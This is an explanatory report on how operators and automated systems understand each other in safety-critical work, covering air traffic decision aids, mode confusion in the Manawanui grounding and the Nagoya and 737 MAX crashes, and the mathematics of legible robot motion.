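# Human-AI Compatibility in Safety-Critical Operation: How Operators and Automated Systems Understand Each Other's Intentions

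## What does it mean for an operator and a machine to be compatible?

Human-AI compatibility is the fit between what a machine does and what its operator expects, understands and intends. The operator is the person who controls or supervises the machine and has to step in when it fails, such as a pilot, a ship's officer, an anaesthetist or an engineer in a power grid control room. The subject belongs mostly to safety-critical industries. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines these as industries where a malfunction may kill or injure people, or seriously harm the environment or property. Airline pilots had similar compatibility problems with their autopilots decades ago, before modern AI.

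In a simple example from air traffic control, two aircraft of the same type fly at the same speed on tracks that cross at a right angle, and they will reach the crossing together unless somebody acts. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on computer advice for controllers, describes four ways to keep them apart by heading changes alone. The controller can turn aircraft A to pass behind B, turn B to pass behind A, send B around in front of A, or turn both a little. Sending B in front adds miles and probably requires more monitoring. The international right-of-way rule favours turning A, because B is on its right. According to Westin, controllers often disregard the rule and put whichever aircraft they like behind the other, because they can then stop monitoring the pair. Others prefer to turn both, so that neither strays far from its route.

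Now suppose the controller has a decision aid, a program that detects such conflicts and proposes solutions. The program displays an arrow on her screen, proposing that she turn B in front of A. The advice is safe, but it isn't what she would have done, and it comes without a reason. She has a few seconds to decide, and her screen is full of other traffic.

### The basic terms

She relies first on her mental model, her understanding of how the aid behaves and when it errs. If she believes that the aid always looks for the shortest route, she will take a detour in front of A for a fault. She also needs situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley divided this into three levels, which the SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide for aviation designers,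 lists as perception, comprehension and projection. The controller perceives two aircraft and their headings, comprehends that they conflict, and projects where each will be after the turn. She can do the first two and still fail to foresee that the turn would bring one of them too close to a third aircraft.

An operator complies with a machine when she follows its advice, whether or not the advice is right, and overrides it when she cancels the advice. Machines can also override people. The NASA study *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) describes airliners whose control systems stop pilots from flying outside preset limits.

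Degree of automation means how much of the work of sensing, deciding and acting the designers have given to the machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the classic ten-step scale in 1978. The arrow on the controller's screen is at step four, where the computer suggests one alternative. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if she approves, at step six she has a limited time to veto it, and at step ten the computer decides everything and ignores her. A single number doesn't fully describe an aid that collects and combines radar data with no human help but leaves every decision to the controller, so later researchers rated four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports a long-running dispute over such scales. Critics find them unscientific and object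 that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders answer that designers must decide how much to automate in any case, and that the scales connect this choice to its effects on workload and situation awareness. The defenders have a point, as long as nobody assumes that every system should be more automated.

Complex machines also have modes. A mode is a state that determines how the machine behaves and how it treats the operator's inputs, so the same lever or button can do different things at different times. An automation surprise, which is an action by the automation that its operator did not expect, often involves modes. Billings lists accidents in which the automation worked as its designers intended but was in a mode incompatible with safe flight in the circumstances. One of them involved an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore.

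*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictability from legibility and defines both mathematically. Roboticists had long assumed that a robot with one would have the other. Predictability is how closely a movement matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it correctly from the movement. When a robot hand reaches for a green object with a red one beside it, a straight reach is predictable, but at first the hand could be heading for either object. Swinging wide of the red object makes the target clear early, but the movement looks odd. The paper compares this to handwriting in a diary, where friends expect a hasty scrawl but don't find it any easier to read.

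Part of the controller's trouble with the arrow is legibility, because she cannot tell whether the proposed turn saves fuel, avoids a third aircraft or comes from a software error. If she had known that the turn was meant to avoid a third aircraft, she might have predicted the same arrow.

The most direct remedy is transparency, the extent to which the machine shows the operator its state, reasoning, confidence and plans. In *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, Bonelli, Borst and colleagues tested three levels of transparency with working controllers. The lowest level showed only the recommended heading. The second added shading over areas that nearby traffic made unusable, and the third also added a text message explaining the solution.

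A different kind of remedy is strategic conformance, which is how closely the machine's way of solving a problem matches the individual operator's. Westin stresses the individual because competent controllers disagree with one another about conflicts like the one above. The match covers both the solution and the strategy that produced it, but the controller sees only the solution. When the program advises what she would have done herself, she will tend to assume, perhaps wrongly, that it used the same strategy.

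### Why accuracy is not compatibility

Bonelli and colleagues worked on MAHALO, a European research project on whether AI for air traffic control should match controllers' behaviour or be understandable to them. They considered each combination of the two properties and gave it a nickname.

| | Reasons unclear (low transparency) | Reasons clear (high transparency) |
|---|---|---|
| **Strange advice (low conformance)** | "Stupid AI" | "Peculiar AI" |
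| **Right advice (high conformance)** | "Confusing AI" | "Perfect AI" |

"Right" here means what the controller herself would have done, which is not always the safest or shortest solution. Advice in any box of the table can therefore be accurate. The arrow that sends B in front of A is safe, but it belongs in the "stupid" box because the controller finds it strange and cannot see the reason for it. Adding a line of text about a third aircraft would move it to "peculiar" without making it more accurate.

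The risk in "confusing AI" is less obvious, since the controller agrees with the advice and accepts it. But she learns nothing about when the program will go wrong, and the next piece of advice may rest on a rule she would never have approved. The "perfect" box has a risk too. Westin repeats an old objection from two earlier researchers, that automation that copies controllers will also copy their mistakes. An operator has little chance of catching an error if she shares it with the machine and finds the machine's reason convincing. The grid was a hypothesis for the project to test, so the nicknames are not findings.

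Still, there is evidence that sound advice is not enough. Westin found that controllers accepted replays of their own solutions more often than replays of a colleague's equally safe ones. He also cites the User Request Evaluation Tool, a program meant to warn controllers of upcoming conflicts. Controllers complained that its advice often came after they had spotted the conflict, and they used it instead to amend routes and replace the strips on which they track flights. The mismatch was in timing, which a measure of accuracy that counts only correct and incorrect warnings would miss.

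### Understanding in both directions

A machine that acts alongside a person also needs some estimate of what that person is trying to do. Billings reported in 1991 that the MD-11 airliner, then new, attempted to infer its pilots' intentions in certain phases of flight and adjusted aircraft and engine settings to match. This saves the crew work if the inference is correct, but otherwise the aircraft changes its settings to suit a plan the crew doesn't have, and the crew has to work out why.

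Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, describe the two directions with a single diagram from control theory. A technician running an industrial oven reads the thermometer, compares the reading with the temperature she wants, and turns a dial to close the gap. An automatic controller does the same with a sensor, a set point and a heater. When both work on one oven, their loops are coupled, and three things can go wrong: one side may lack information that the other has, their targets may conflict, or one side may be unable to act effectively on the result. Schrills and Franke ask that targets and methods avoid contradiction on the points that matter, but the targets need not be identical. That seems the right standard for the air traffic controller too. She and the aid can weigh fuel and workload differently, provided both keep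 the aircraft apart. Schrills and Franke offer the model as a framework for designers and say that it still needs empirical validation.

The most practical list of requirements for design work comes from robotics. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that people and robots that depend on each other in a task need observability, predictability and directability, and that each requirement applies to both parties.

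Observability means that each party makes its relevant status and information about the task visible to the other, and can interpret the signals it gets back. The controller needs to see which aircraft the aid has taken into account. The aid needs a record of what she has just told a pilot over the radio, or it will compute advice for a situation that has changed. Predictability means that each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. (Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the distinction between predictability and legibility but combine the two for simplicity; this report keeps them separate.) Directability means that each can influence what the other does, whether by command, suggestion or warning. The controller should be able to rule out any turn for B and get a new proposal. The aid also directs her, mildly, through the arrow on her screen.

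Johnson and colleagues cite a field study that shows the problems that arise when operators cannot observe, predict or direct a machine. A team of scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. They could not watch it carry out their commands, were often puzzled about why it had made a decision, and had no authority over some of its actions. Too much information can be as bad as too little, however, so Johnson and colleagues tell designers to provide just enough observability, predictability and directability for the task.

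### From supervision to teaming

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts made the first systematic attempt to divide work between people and machines. He listed eleven statements about which of the two performs a given function better, and designers could use such a list to assign tasks. By the 1970s machines had taken over so much moment-to-moment control that the operator's job had fundamentally changed. Sheridan and others named the new arrangement supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to one or more machines, watches them and takes over when something goes wrong. According to the SafeTeam Consortium's guide, the operator now has to understand another controller's actions and accept or reject them. Operators don't have to do this with hand tools, so the problem of compatibility, in the sense used here, begins with supervisory control.

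Aviation faced the problem of compatibility early. Billings quotes a plan in which the American airlines' trade association doubted that anyone yet knew how to make automated systems "fully compatible with the capabilities and limitations of the humans in the system". Accident rates had held steady or fallen in the decade since highly automated two-pilot airliners entered service, and automatic warnings of approaching ground had sharply reduced one of the worst kinds of crash. But Billings, who did not oppose automation, saw a new class of accident in the interaction between crews and their automation, and he listed predictability and comprehensibility among the attributes aircraft automation should have.

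The more recent idea of human-autonomy teaming treats the machine as a teammate. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a NASA paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, uses the term for operators and automated systems that depend on each other and have to coordinate to complete a task. The paper builds on crew resource management, the training that airlines introduced after a run of accidents in which sound aircraft crashed because the crew worked badly together. In one of its routines, a pilot states an intention before acting on it, such as "I intend to turn right", a colleague checks this against the plan, and both then watch the result. Shively and colleagues want pilots and software to work together in a similar way. Johnson and colleagues also arrive at teaming, but through a criticism of supervisory control, which they say divides up the tasks but gives little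 guidance on how to coordinate them.

It is doubtful that software can really be a teammate, but the question matters little here. Schrills and Franke don't use the metaphor. They treat AI as a continuation of automation that makes the familiar problems worse, because it is more opaque and its outputs are less regular. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which is about people who judge the output of AI systems, draws on an older tradition that studies the person and the aid as one joint system. Its lesson is that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee good judgement, so someone has to design how the person and the aid work together.

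### One word, several meanings

"Compatibility" has no agreed definition, and the field's other terms are also unsettled. Bach and colleagues reviewed research across safety-critical industries and found no common term even for the interaction between people and AI, and some terms that had several meanings. Researchers who study how inventions spread use compatibility for the fit that users perceive between a technology and their own values, experience and needs. Ergonomists apply it to controls, as when an up-down lever, rather than a rotary switch, lowers the landing gear. Westin arranges such uses in levels, from physical controls through displays and communication styles up to decision-making, where he places strategic conformance. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) uses the word much more broadly, for an organisation keeping its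 technology, its people's skills and the demands of the outside world adjusted to one another. Machine-learning researchers use it for a score that measures how much of a model's earlier correct behaviour survives an update.

Alignment is easily confused with compatibility. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with military systems, defines alignment as agreement between a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs and the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that human commanders set. The arrow on the controller's screen could meet that definition, since it keeps the aircraft apart as everyone wants, and still baffle her. But the two ideas can overlap. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) comes close to describing compatibility when it counts an interaction as safe if people can anticipate what a system is likely to do, including how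 it might behave unpredictably, early enough to intervene effectively.

From here on, compatibility means that the operator can predict the machine, read its intent and direct it, and that the machine acts in line with what the operator is trying to achieve. This includes strategic conformance and the preservation of behaviour across updates, but not the shape of levers or the wider fit between a technology and an organisation.

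## Why are operators surprised by automation that works as designed?

Automation can surprise its operator even when nothing is broken. The cause is often mode confusion, in which the machine changes mode and the operator doesn't notice or misunderstands what the new mode does. Her mental model still describes the old mode, so she gives commands that would make sense there. The machine follows the rules of the new mode, so her commands and the machine's work against each other. When the machine doesn't respond, she naturally repeats the command or pushes harder, which in some modes makes things worse.

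### A ship that would not turn

HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy survey ship, ran onto a reef in Samoa on 5 October 2024. All 75 people on board got off safely, and the ship sank the next day. Two swivelling propellers, called azimuth thrusters, drove and steered the ship. In autopilot, a computer turned the thrusters to hold a set course. With the ship "in hand", an officer on the bridge controlled them directly. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui*, published in final form in April 2025, reconstructs the last minutes before the grounding from the ship's data recorder.

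At about 18:13:08 the ship went into autopilot on a course towards the reef. Half a minute later the officer controlling it was discussing machinery breakdown drills with a colleague. At 18:14:47 he tried to turn to starboard, and the thrusters didn't follow. A minute later he reported that he had no steering to starboard. He then ordered the thrusters astern and raised the power to 80 per cent, and soon to 100. The ship sped up, apparently because the thrusters took the extra power while the autopilot kept them pointing ahead. It was moving at about 6 knots before he tried to turn and nearly 11 when it hit the reef at 18:17:59. Nobody switched off the autopilot until 18:27:40.

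The crew thought the thruster controls had failed, according to a New Zealand Defence Force statement in November 2024. This was a reasonable guess, since a thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand a week earlier. Following the drill for a thruster failure could still have saved the ship, because the first step is to take the ship out of autopilot. The Court found no evidence of a steering or power failure and attributed the grounding to human error, with twelve contributing factors that included gaps in training and poor supervision. Mode confusion therefore explains why the ship didn't turn, but only partly explains why nobody identified the problem in three minutes.

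### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, was about to land at Nagoya in Japan with 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand and the captain was monitoring. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the "go lever", which starts a go-around, a maneuver in which the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away to try again. The go lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots move their fingers in the same direction to trigger the go lever as to grip the thrust lever. A hundred seconds later, the aircraft hit the ground beside the runway, and 264 people died.

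What happened in between depends on two parts of the tail. The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the back, and the elevators are hinged surfaces along its rear edge. Pushing the control wheel forward moves the elevators and lowers the nose. The stabiliser moves more slowly and sets the aircraft's overall balance, or trim, so that the pilot doesn't have to push or pull constantly. The timings below count from when the first officer triggered the lever and come from the official Japanese report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

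| Seconds | The crew | The automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggers the go lever by accident | Flight guidance changes to go-around mode and thrust rises |
| 5–7 | Captain notices and tells him to "disengage it" | Go-around mode stays on |
| 13 | First officer is pushing the nose down to get back to the landing path; one of the pilots switches on both autopilots | Autopilots engage in go-around mode |
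| 13–31 | First officer keeps pushing | Autopilots move the stabiliser from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up, close to its limit |
| 25 and 40 | Captain points out that the aircraft is still in go-around mode | Go-around mode stays on |
| 44 | First officer switches off the autopilots | Stabiliser stays at 12.3° |
| 52 | Crew continue the approach, losing speed | A protection against stalling raises the thrust sharply, which pushes the nose up |
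| 58 | Captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward | Stabiliser is still at 12.3°, and the aircraft starts to climb |
| 66 | Captain gives up the landing and applies full thrust | The extra thrust pushes the nose up further |
| 80–86 | Crew try to recover | Stall warning sounds; the aircraft stalls and peaks at about 1,730 feet |
| 100 | Aircraft hits the ground | |

The crew were trying to land, but from second 13 the autopilots were flying a go-around. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought that the pilots may have switched them on to help them return to the landing path. When the first officer's push overrode the autopilots' command to the elevators, the autopilots raised the nose with the stabiliser instead. For a while his push and the stabiliser roughly cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and even began to descend, as the crew wanted, while the stabiliser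 moved almost to its limit. But the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so the stabiliser was bound to overpower his push eventually. He also pressed the trim switch on his control wheel three times, presumably to relieve the force, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is on.

The crew knew which mode they were in, since the captain read it off the display and said so repeatedly. But they apparently didn't know how to get out of it. Pressing the button for land mode had no effect unless they first selected other modes for both the aircraft's direction and its vertical path. The Commission concluded that they had probably pressed only the land button.

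They may also have misunderstood what pushing would do. In other phases of an approach, an A300 pilot could push or pull against the autopilot to help it capture the landing path. The Commission suggests that this experience, or the captain's years on the Boeing 747, led them to think they could overpower the autopilot in any mode. The manual cautioned against this, but in terms that pilots found hard to understand, and the aircraft gave no warning that the stabiliser was near its limit. Switching off the autopilots at second 44 was the right action, but it left the first officer with an aircraft that was badly out of trim for a reason he couldn't see.

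Before the accident, Airbus had issued a modification that made the autopilot disconnect if a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had recommended the modification but not required it, and China Airlines had not yet installed it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed both facts among twelve causes, along with poor coordination between the pilots. For instance, the first officer did not mention the unusual force on the wheel until second 46. Airbus made the modification mandatory after the accident. American investigators also asked for an alert whenever the stabiliser moves, whatever is moving it.

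### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the pilots at Nagoya, who could read the name of the mode, most 737 MAX pilots didn't know that the system moving their stabiliser existed. Boeing had put larger engines on an established design, and these tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that Boeing wanted the new model to handle so much like the old one that pilots would need no simulator training.

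MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. The sensor was faulty, so "works as designed" applies here only to the software, which received a dangerously high reading and responded as its designers had specified.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what followed. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up with the switches on their control wheels, but using the switches also reset MCAS, and five seconds after they let go, it trimmed the nose down again. MCAS was inactive while the flaps were briefly extended, but afterwards this cycle repeated more than twenty times in six minutes. The pilots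 didn't fully counter the last few nose-down movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

KNKT lists three ways the pilots could have recovered. They could have held the trim switches long enough to restore the trim fully each time, turned off the electric trim with two cut-out switches, or stopped using the trim switches altogether so that MCAS wouldn't reset. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS would not have thought of the third option.

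On 10 March 2019 the same sequence began on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, with one sensor reading 59 degrees higher than its twin. Boeing and the American regulator had by then sent out instructions about the cut-out switches, and this crew used them. But the nose was still trimmed down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have turned the electric trim back on and briefly trimmed the nose up. Five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. All 157 people on board died.

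Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force and follow any procedure they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). KNKT gives the assumed response time as three seconds. On this basis, Boeing classed an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", so it didn't have to carry out its more rigorous failure analyses.

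The pilots initially reacted as fast as Boeing expected. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. But he was reacting to the force he felt on the column, and he didn't use the trim switches until MCAS had run for its full ten seconds. At the second activation he took eight seconds to trim. Another crew, who had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, also pulled back within two or three seconds, but KNKT found that they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. An extra pilot in their cockpit also pointed out that the aircraft was diving.

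The US House Transportation Committee's investigation of the aircraft (2020) found internal Boeing data showing that a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". The committee gives the official assumption as four seconds, while KNKT gives three. The difference may come from what each counts, since guidance quoted by KNKT allows at least one second to recognise a failure and at least three more before the pilot acts. The guidance gives these as minimum delays for testers to allow for, so they are not evidence that an airline crew will respond that quickly.

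The simulator tests also left out much of what makes the problem hard to recognise. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a bad sensor, so the test pilots did not face the warnings that the sensor set off in a real failure. These were the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that the crew would trim each one out. On the Lion Air flight the activations added up until the pull on the column reached 103 pounds, and the pilots could no longer hold their altitude.

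Boeing's defence is that pilots already had a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and that the previous day's crew used it and landed safely. This is true, and it shows that pilots could survive the failure. But KNKT points out that the training for the new model didn't cover the procedure again, and that nothing in the cockpit linked the stabiliser's movement to the procedure. The movement also stopped whenever the pilots trimmed, so it can't have looked much like the continuous runaway Boeing had in mind. Boeing's central mistake was to treat feeling a force and understanding its cause as a single event. These pilots took about two seconds to feel the force, but one crew took nearly four minutes to understand its cause and the next crew never did.

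### What accident reports can and cannot show

Flight recorders log the inputs of both pilot and machine, often to the second, so these reports are very good evidence of how a surprise unfolds. They are much weaker evidence of what people were thinking. Both pilots died in the Nagoya crash, and investigators could not establish which of them had switched on the autopilots or why.

The reports also exist only because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often operators are surprised or how many accidents the same automation has prevented. The Lion Air flight of the day before is a rare example of a surprise that was documented even though the flight landed safely. Its captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser or the cut-out switches. If the aircraft had not crashed the next morning, there would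 be almost no record of what happened.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. Readers of the Nagoya report know the stabiliser's angle to a tenth of a degree, so the captain's failure to work it out can look like incompetence. The Commission calls his judgement inadequate and his takeover late, although he took over less than a minute after the first officer touched the lever. Researchers disagree about how to treat such cases. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker contrast a model that measures the individual's thinking against a norm with a "sensemaking" model, which examines how people and equipment together arrive at an understanding of events. The sensemaking model is more useful to designers, because they can't work out what to change from a finding that the operator should have noticed.

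Investigators are aware of these limits. KNKT warns that its reports, which are meant only to improve safety, "may be misleading if used for any other purpose". The NTSB stressed that it did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations on the 737 MAX.

### How often does it happen?

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots' trouble with automated cockpits at a time when little was known about its causes. They focused on the flight management system, one of the cockpit's core computers. They surveyed pilots about specific incidents with the system, observed pilots retraining for a computerised cockpit, and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and kept track of what it was doing. Combining these methods matters because each has a weakness. Pilots remember striking incidents best, trainees are new to the equipment,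 and an experiment is artificial.

Sarter and Woods later singled out a lack of mode awareness as one of the most serious problems. Mode awareness means knowing what the system is doing in its present mode and what it will do next. The Nagoya captain lacked the second part. He knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode but did not foresee that the autopilot would respond to his first officer's push by moving the stabiliser.

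The best figures on how often automation surprises occur come from *Automation surprise* (2017), for which De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The pilots had about three surprises each per year, and fewer than one in ten of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years. These figures depend on what pilots noticed and remembered, so they miss cases where a pilot never found out that she was in the wrong mode.

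Operators may often fail to notice which mode the automation is in. AeroSafety World (2010) reports on Hemant Bhana's survey of pilots at a US airline, which received 276 answers to one of its main questions. One problem it covers is failing to notice the mode after reprogramming the flight management system or after another distraction. The officer on the *Manawanui* also said that a colleague's question had distracted him during the ship's survey work.

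De Boer and Hurts conclude that automation surprise comes from the complexity of systems and their displays "rather than cognitive errors". Their data support the first half of this better than the second. Surprises were more common with more complex flight control modes, but also among less experienced pilots and on duty periods of more than eight hours, so the pilot's state matters too. Still, an airline can't give every pilot decades of experience, and training has limits. After the Nagoya accident, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission likewise doubted that routine training could fully prepare crews to use unfamiliar functions in an emergency that leaves them little capacity to think. It therefore asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the modes, displays and warnings, taking into account how pilots think and behave under stress.

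## How can a machine's actions show what it is about to do?

The pilots at Nagoya could read the name of the autopilot's mode, but they couldn't see the stabiliser moving behind them. A robot arm moves in full view of the people around it, so its designers can shape the movement itself to show where the arm is going. Most motion planning just looks for an efficient path, which is all a robot needs when it works alone. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that robots working beside people must plan their movements differently, and they distinguished legibility from predictability.

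People reason about actions in two directions. Predictability depends on reasoning from goal to action, as when you expect a colleague who wants coffee to pour beans into the grinder. Legibility depends on reasoning from action to goal, as when you see her pouring the beans and infer that she wants coffee. When a robot could only be reaching for one object, a direct reach is both predictable and legible. The two properties can conflict when another possible target is close by, as with the green and red objects in the first section.

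### The mathematics

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to pursue its goal efficiently, as they expect of each other. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action, and even infants show surprise when an action doesn't fit its apparent goal. The theory expresses inefficiency as a cost, C, which assigns a number to every possible path. The cost can be the path's length, or it can include closeness to obstacles and anything else the observer expects the robot to avoid. The cheapest path is the most predictable one, and the score of any other path falls exponentially as its cost rises:

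predictability = exp(−C)

For legibility, the robot has to estimate what the observer will infer from the movement so far. It uses Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of seeing a movement, given a goal, into the probability of the goal, given the movement. Observers find inefficient paths unlikely but not impossible, so the theory again makes a path's probability fall exponentially with its cost. The robot could finish its movement in endless ways, and an approximation replaces them all with the cheapest. The probability that the observer gives to a goal G is then proportional to:

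P(G) × exp(−D)

D = cost so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G

P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved. D is the extra cost of the detour the robot has made if G is its goal. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over a movement of duration T:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, where f(t) = T − t

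The weight f(t) is the time remaining, so evidence near the start of a reach counts most. This matters because an observer can identify the goal of any reach once it arrives.

Suppose a robot hand starts at (0, 0) and is reaching for an object at (3, 4), with a rival object at (−3, 4). Both objects are 5 units away, the observer considers them equally likely targets, and paths are scored only by length. The table compares a straight reach with one that sidesteps one unit and then heads straight for the object.

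| | Straight reach | Sidestep first |
|---|---|---|
| Position after one unit of travel | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Detour if the goal is (3, 4) | 0 | 0.47 |
| Detour if the goal is (−3, 4) | 0.82 | 1.66 |
| Probability of the true goal at this point | 69% | 77% |
| Length of the whole path | 5.00 | 5.47 |
| Legibility of the whole path, at constant speed | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For the straight reach, exp(0) is 1 and exp(−0.82) is 0.44, so the true goal's probability is 1/1.44, or about 69%. The sidestep is an inefficient way to reach either object, but it is much more inefficient for the rival, and the formula depends only on how the two compare. The sidestep makes the path about 9% longer and lowers its predictability score by 38%.

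How much a robot should exaggerate depends on the scene. If the example were half the size, a straight reach that had covered a fifth of the distance would give the true goal a probability of only 60%, so short reaches need more exaggeration. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because swinging to either side would suggest a neighbouring object. Exaggeration can also be a problem near obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the most legible path passes much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because the path bends away from the rival object and towards the obstacle.

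### How people read the movements

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory on 432 people recruited online. They made videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human each reaching for one of two objects placed close together. They cropped out the human's head to hide the gaze. Each reach had a predictable version and a legible version. Some participants were told the goal, drew the movement they expected, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others weren't told the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

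Participants who had to guess the goal did better with the legible reaches. Wrong guesses scored zero, and correct guesses scored more the earlier they came. Participants averaged 6.75 for the legible reaches and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Those who knew the goal rated the predictable reaches 0.8 points closer to what they expected. These results support the claim that legibility and predictability can conflict, but both effects were small, and the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in people's responses.

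The theory did not hold for HERB, whose "predictable" reach matched expectations no better than its legible one. (The paper reports the expected difference for both the dot and the human, but the printed p-value for the human, 0.28, doesn't support a difference there and may be a misprint.) The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the arm to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

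The theory's most serious weakness is that the cost C has to match what a particular observer thinks an efficient robot would do. The robot could learn this from movements that she demonstrates, although this is difficult for an arm with many joints. Alternatively, she could get used to the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa report early results in which familiarity helped people predict some kinds of motion but had severe limits, especially with less natural movements. Almost all of the participants in this research were novices watching simple reaches. An operator who works with the same arm every day should know better how it tends to move, but these experiments can't show how much exaggeration she would still need.

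### How much exaggeration is too much?

The legibility formula doesn't limit how far a robot detours to signal its goal. In the example above, a sidestep of ten units would raise the probability of the true goal above 99%, but the whole path would be 18 units long. A real observer would probably conclude that the robot was broken or had a different goal. The formula cannot represent either possibility because it only compares the goals on its list.

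Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore added a limit called a trust region. The robot looks for the most legible path whose cost stays below a ceiling, β. In the example, a β of 5.5 allowed the one-unit sidestep but not a much larger one. The name reflects the idea that the model of the observer can be trusted only while the movement stays reasonably close to what she expects.

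To find where the ceiling should be, Dragan and Srinivasa showed each person one of seven paths taken by a dot, from a straight line to an extreme curve with β at 320, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. It did not fall significantly at the extreme, although they had predicted that it would. But people who saw the most extreme path answered either almost at once or near the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them.

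In a follow-up, researchers stopped the video halfway and asked 90 people to name the goal and rate their confidence. Confidence, which counted against people who guessed wrong, was higher at β = 40 than for either the straight path or the extreme curve. People who saw the extreme curve were also much more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. The evidence that too much exaggeration does harm comes from a fairly small study of a dot on a screen. The figure of 40 doesn't carry over to other machines, since it depends on the scene and on how the researchers measured the cost of a path.

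More recent work lets designers choose how much a robot exaggerates its movements. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a system with a setting that runs from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). In simulated reaching tasks, measured legibility rose smoothly with the setting, and the arm still reached its target. No people took part, so it is unclear whether an observer would notice the intermediate steps. Someone also has to choose the setting. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier system for requiring manual tuning and ignoring how ambiguous the scene is. The criticism is fair, because a robot facing a single object has no reason to exaggerate.

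### From movements to plans

Many machines act through a series of separate steps, such as fetching tools or searching rooms. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) applies similar ideas to plans made of such steps. A plan is legible if the steps taken so far leave the observer with few possible goals to consider.

They also define explicability, which means acting as the observer thinks a sensible machine would. To score a plan, the robot works out which plans the observer expects and measures how far its own plan is from the nearest of them, either in cost or in the actions themselves. In one of the book's examples, a robot takes a roundabout route because its protruding arm might hit a wall. Someone who hasn't thought about the arm expects the robot to go straight and sees no reason for the detour.

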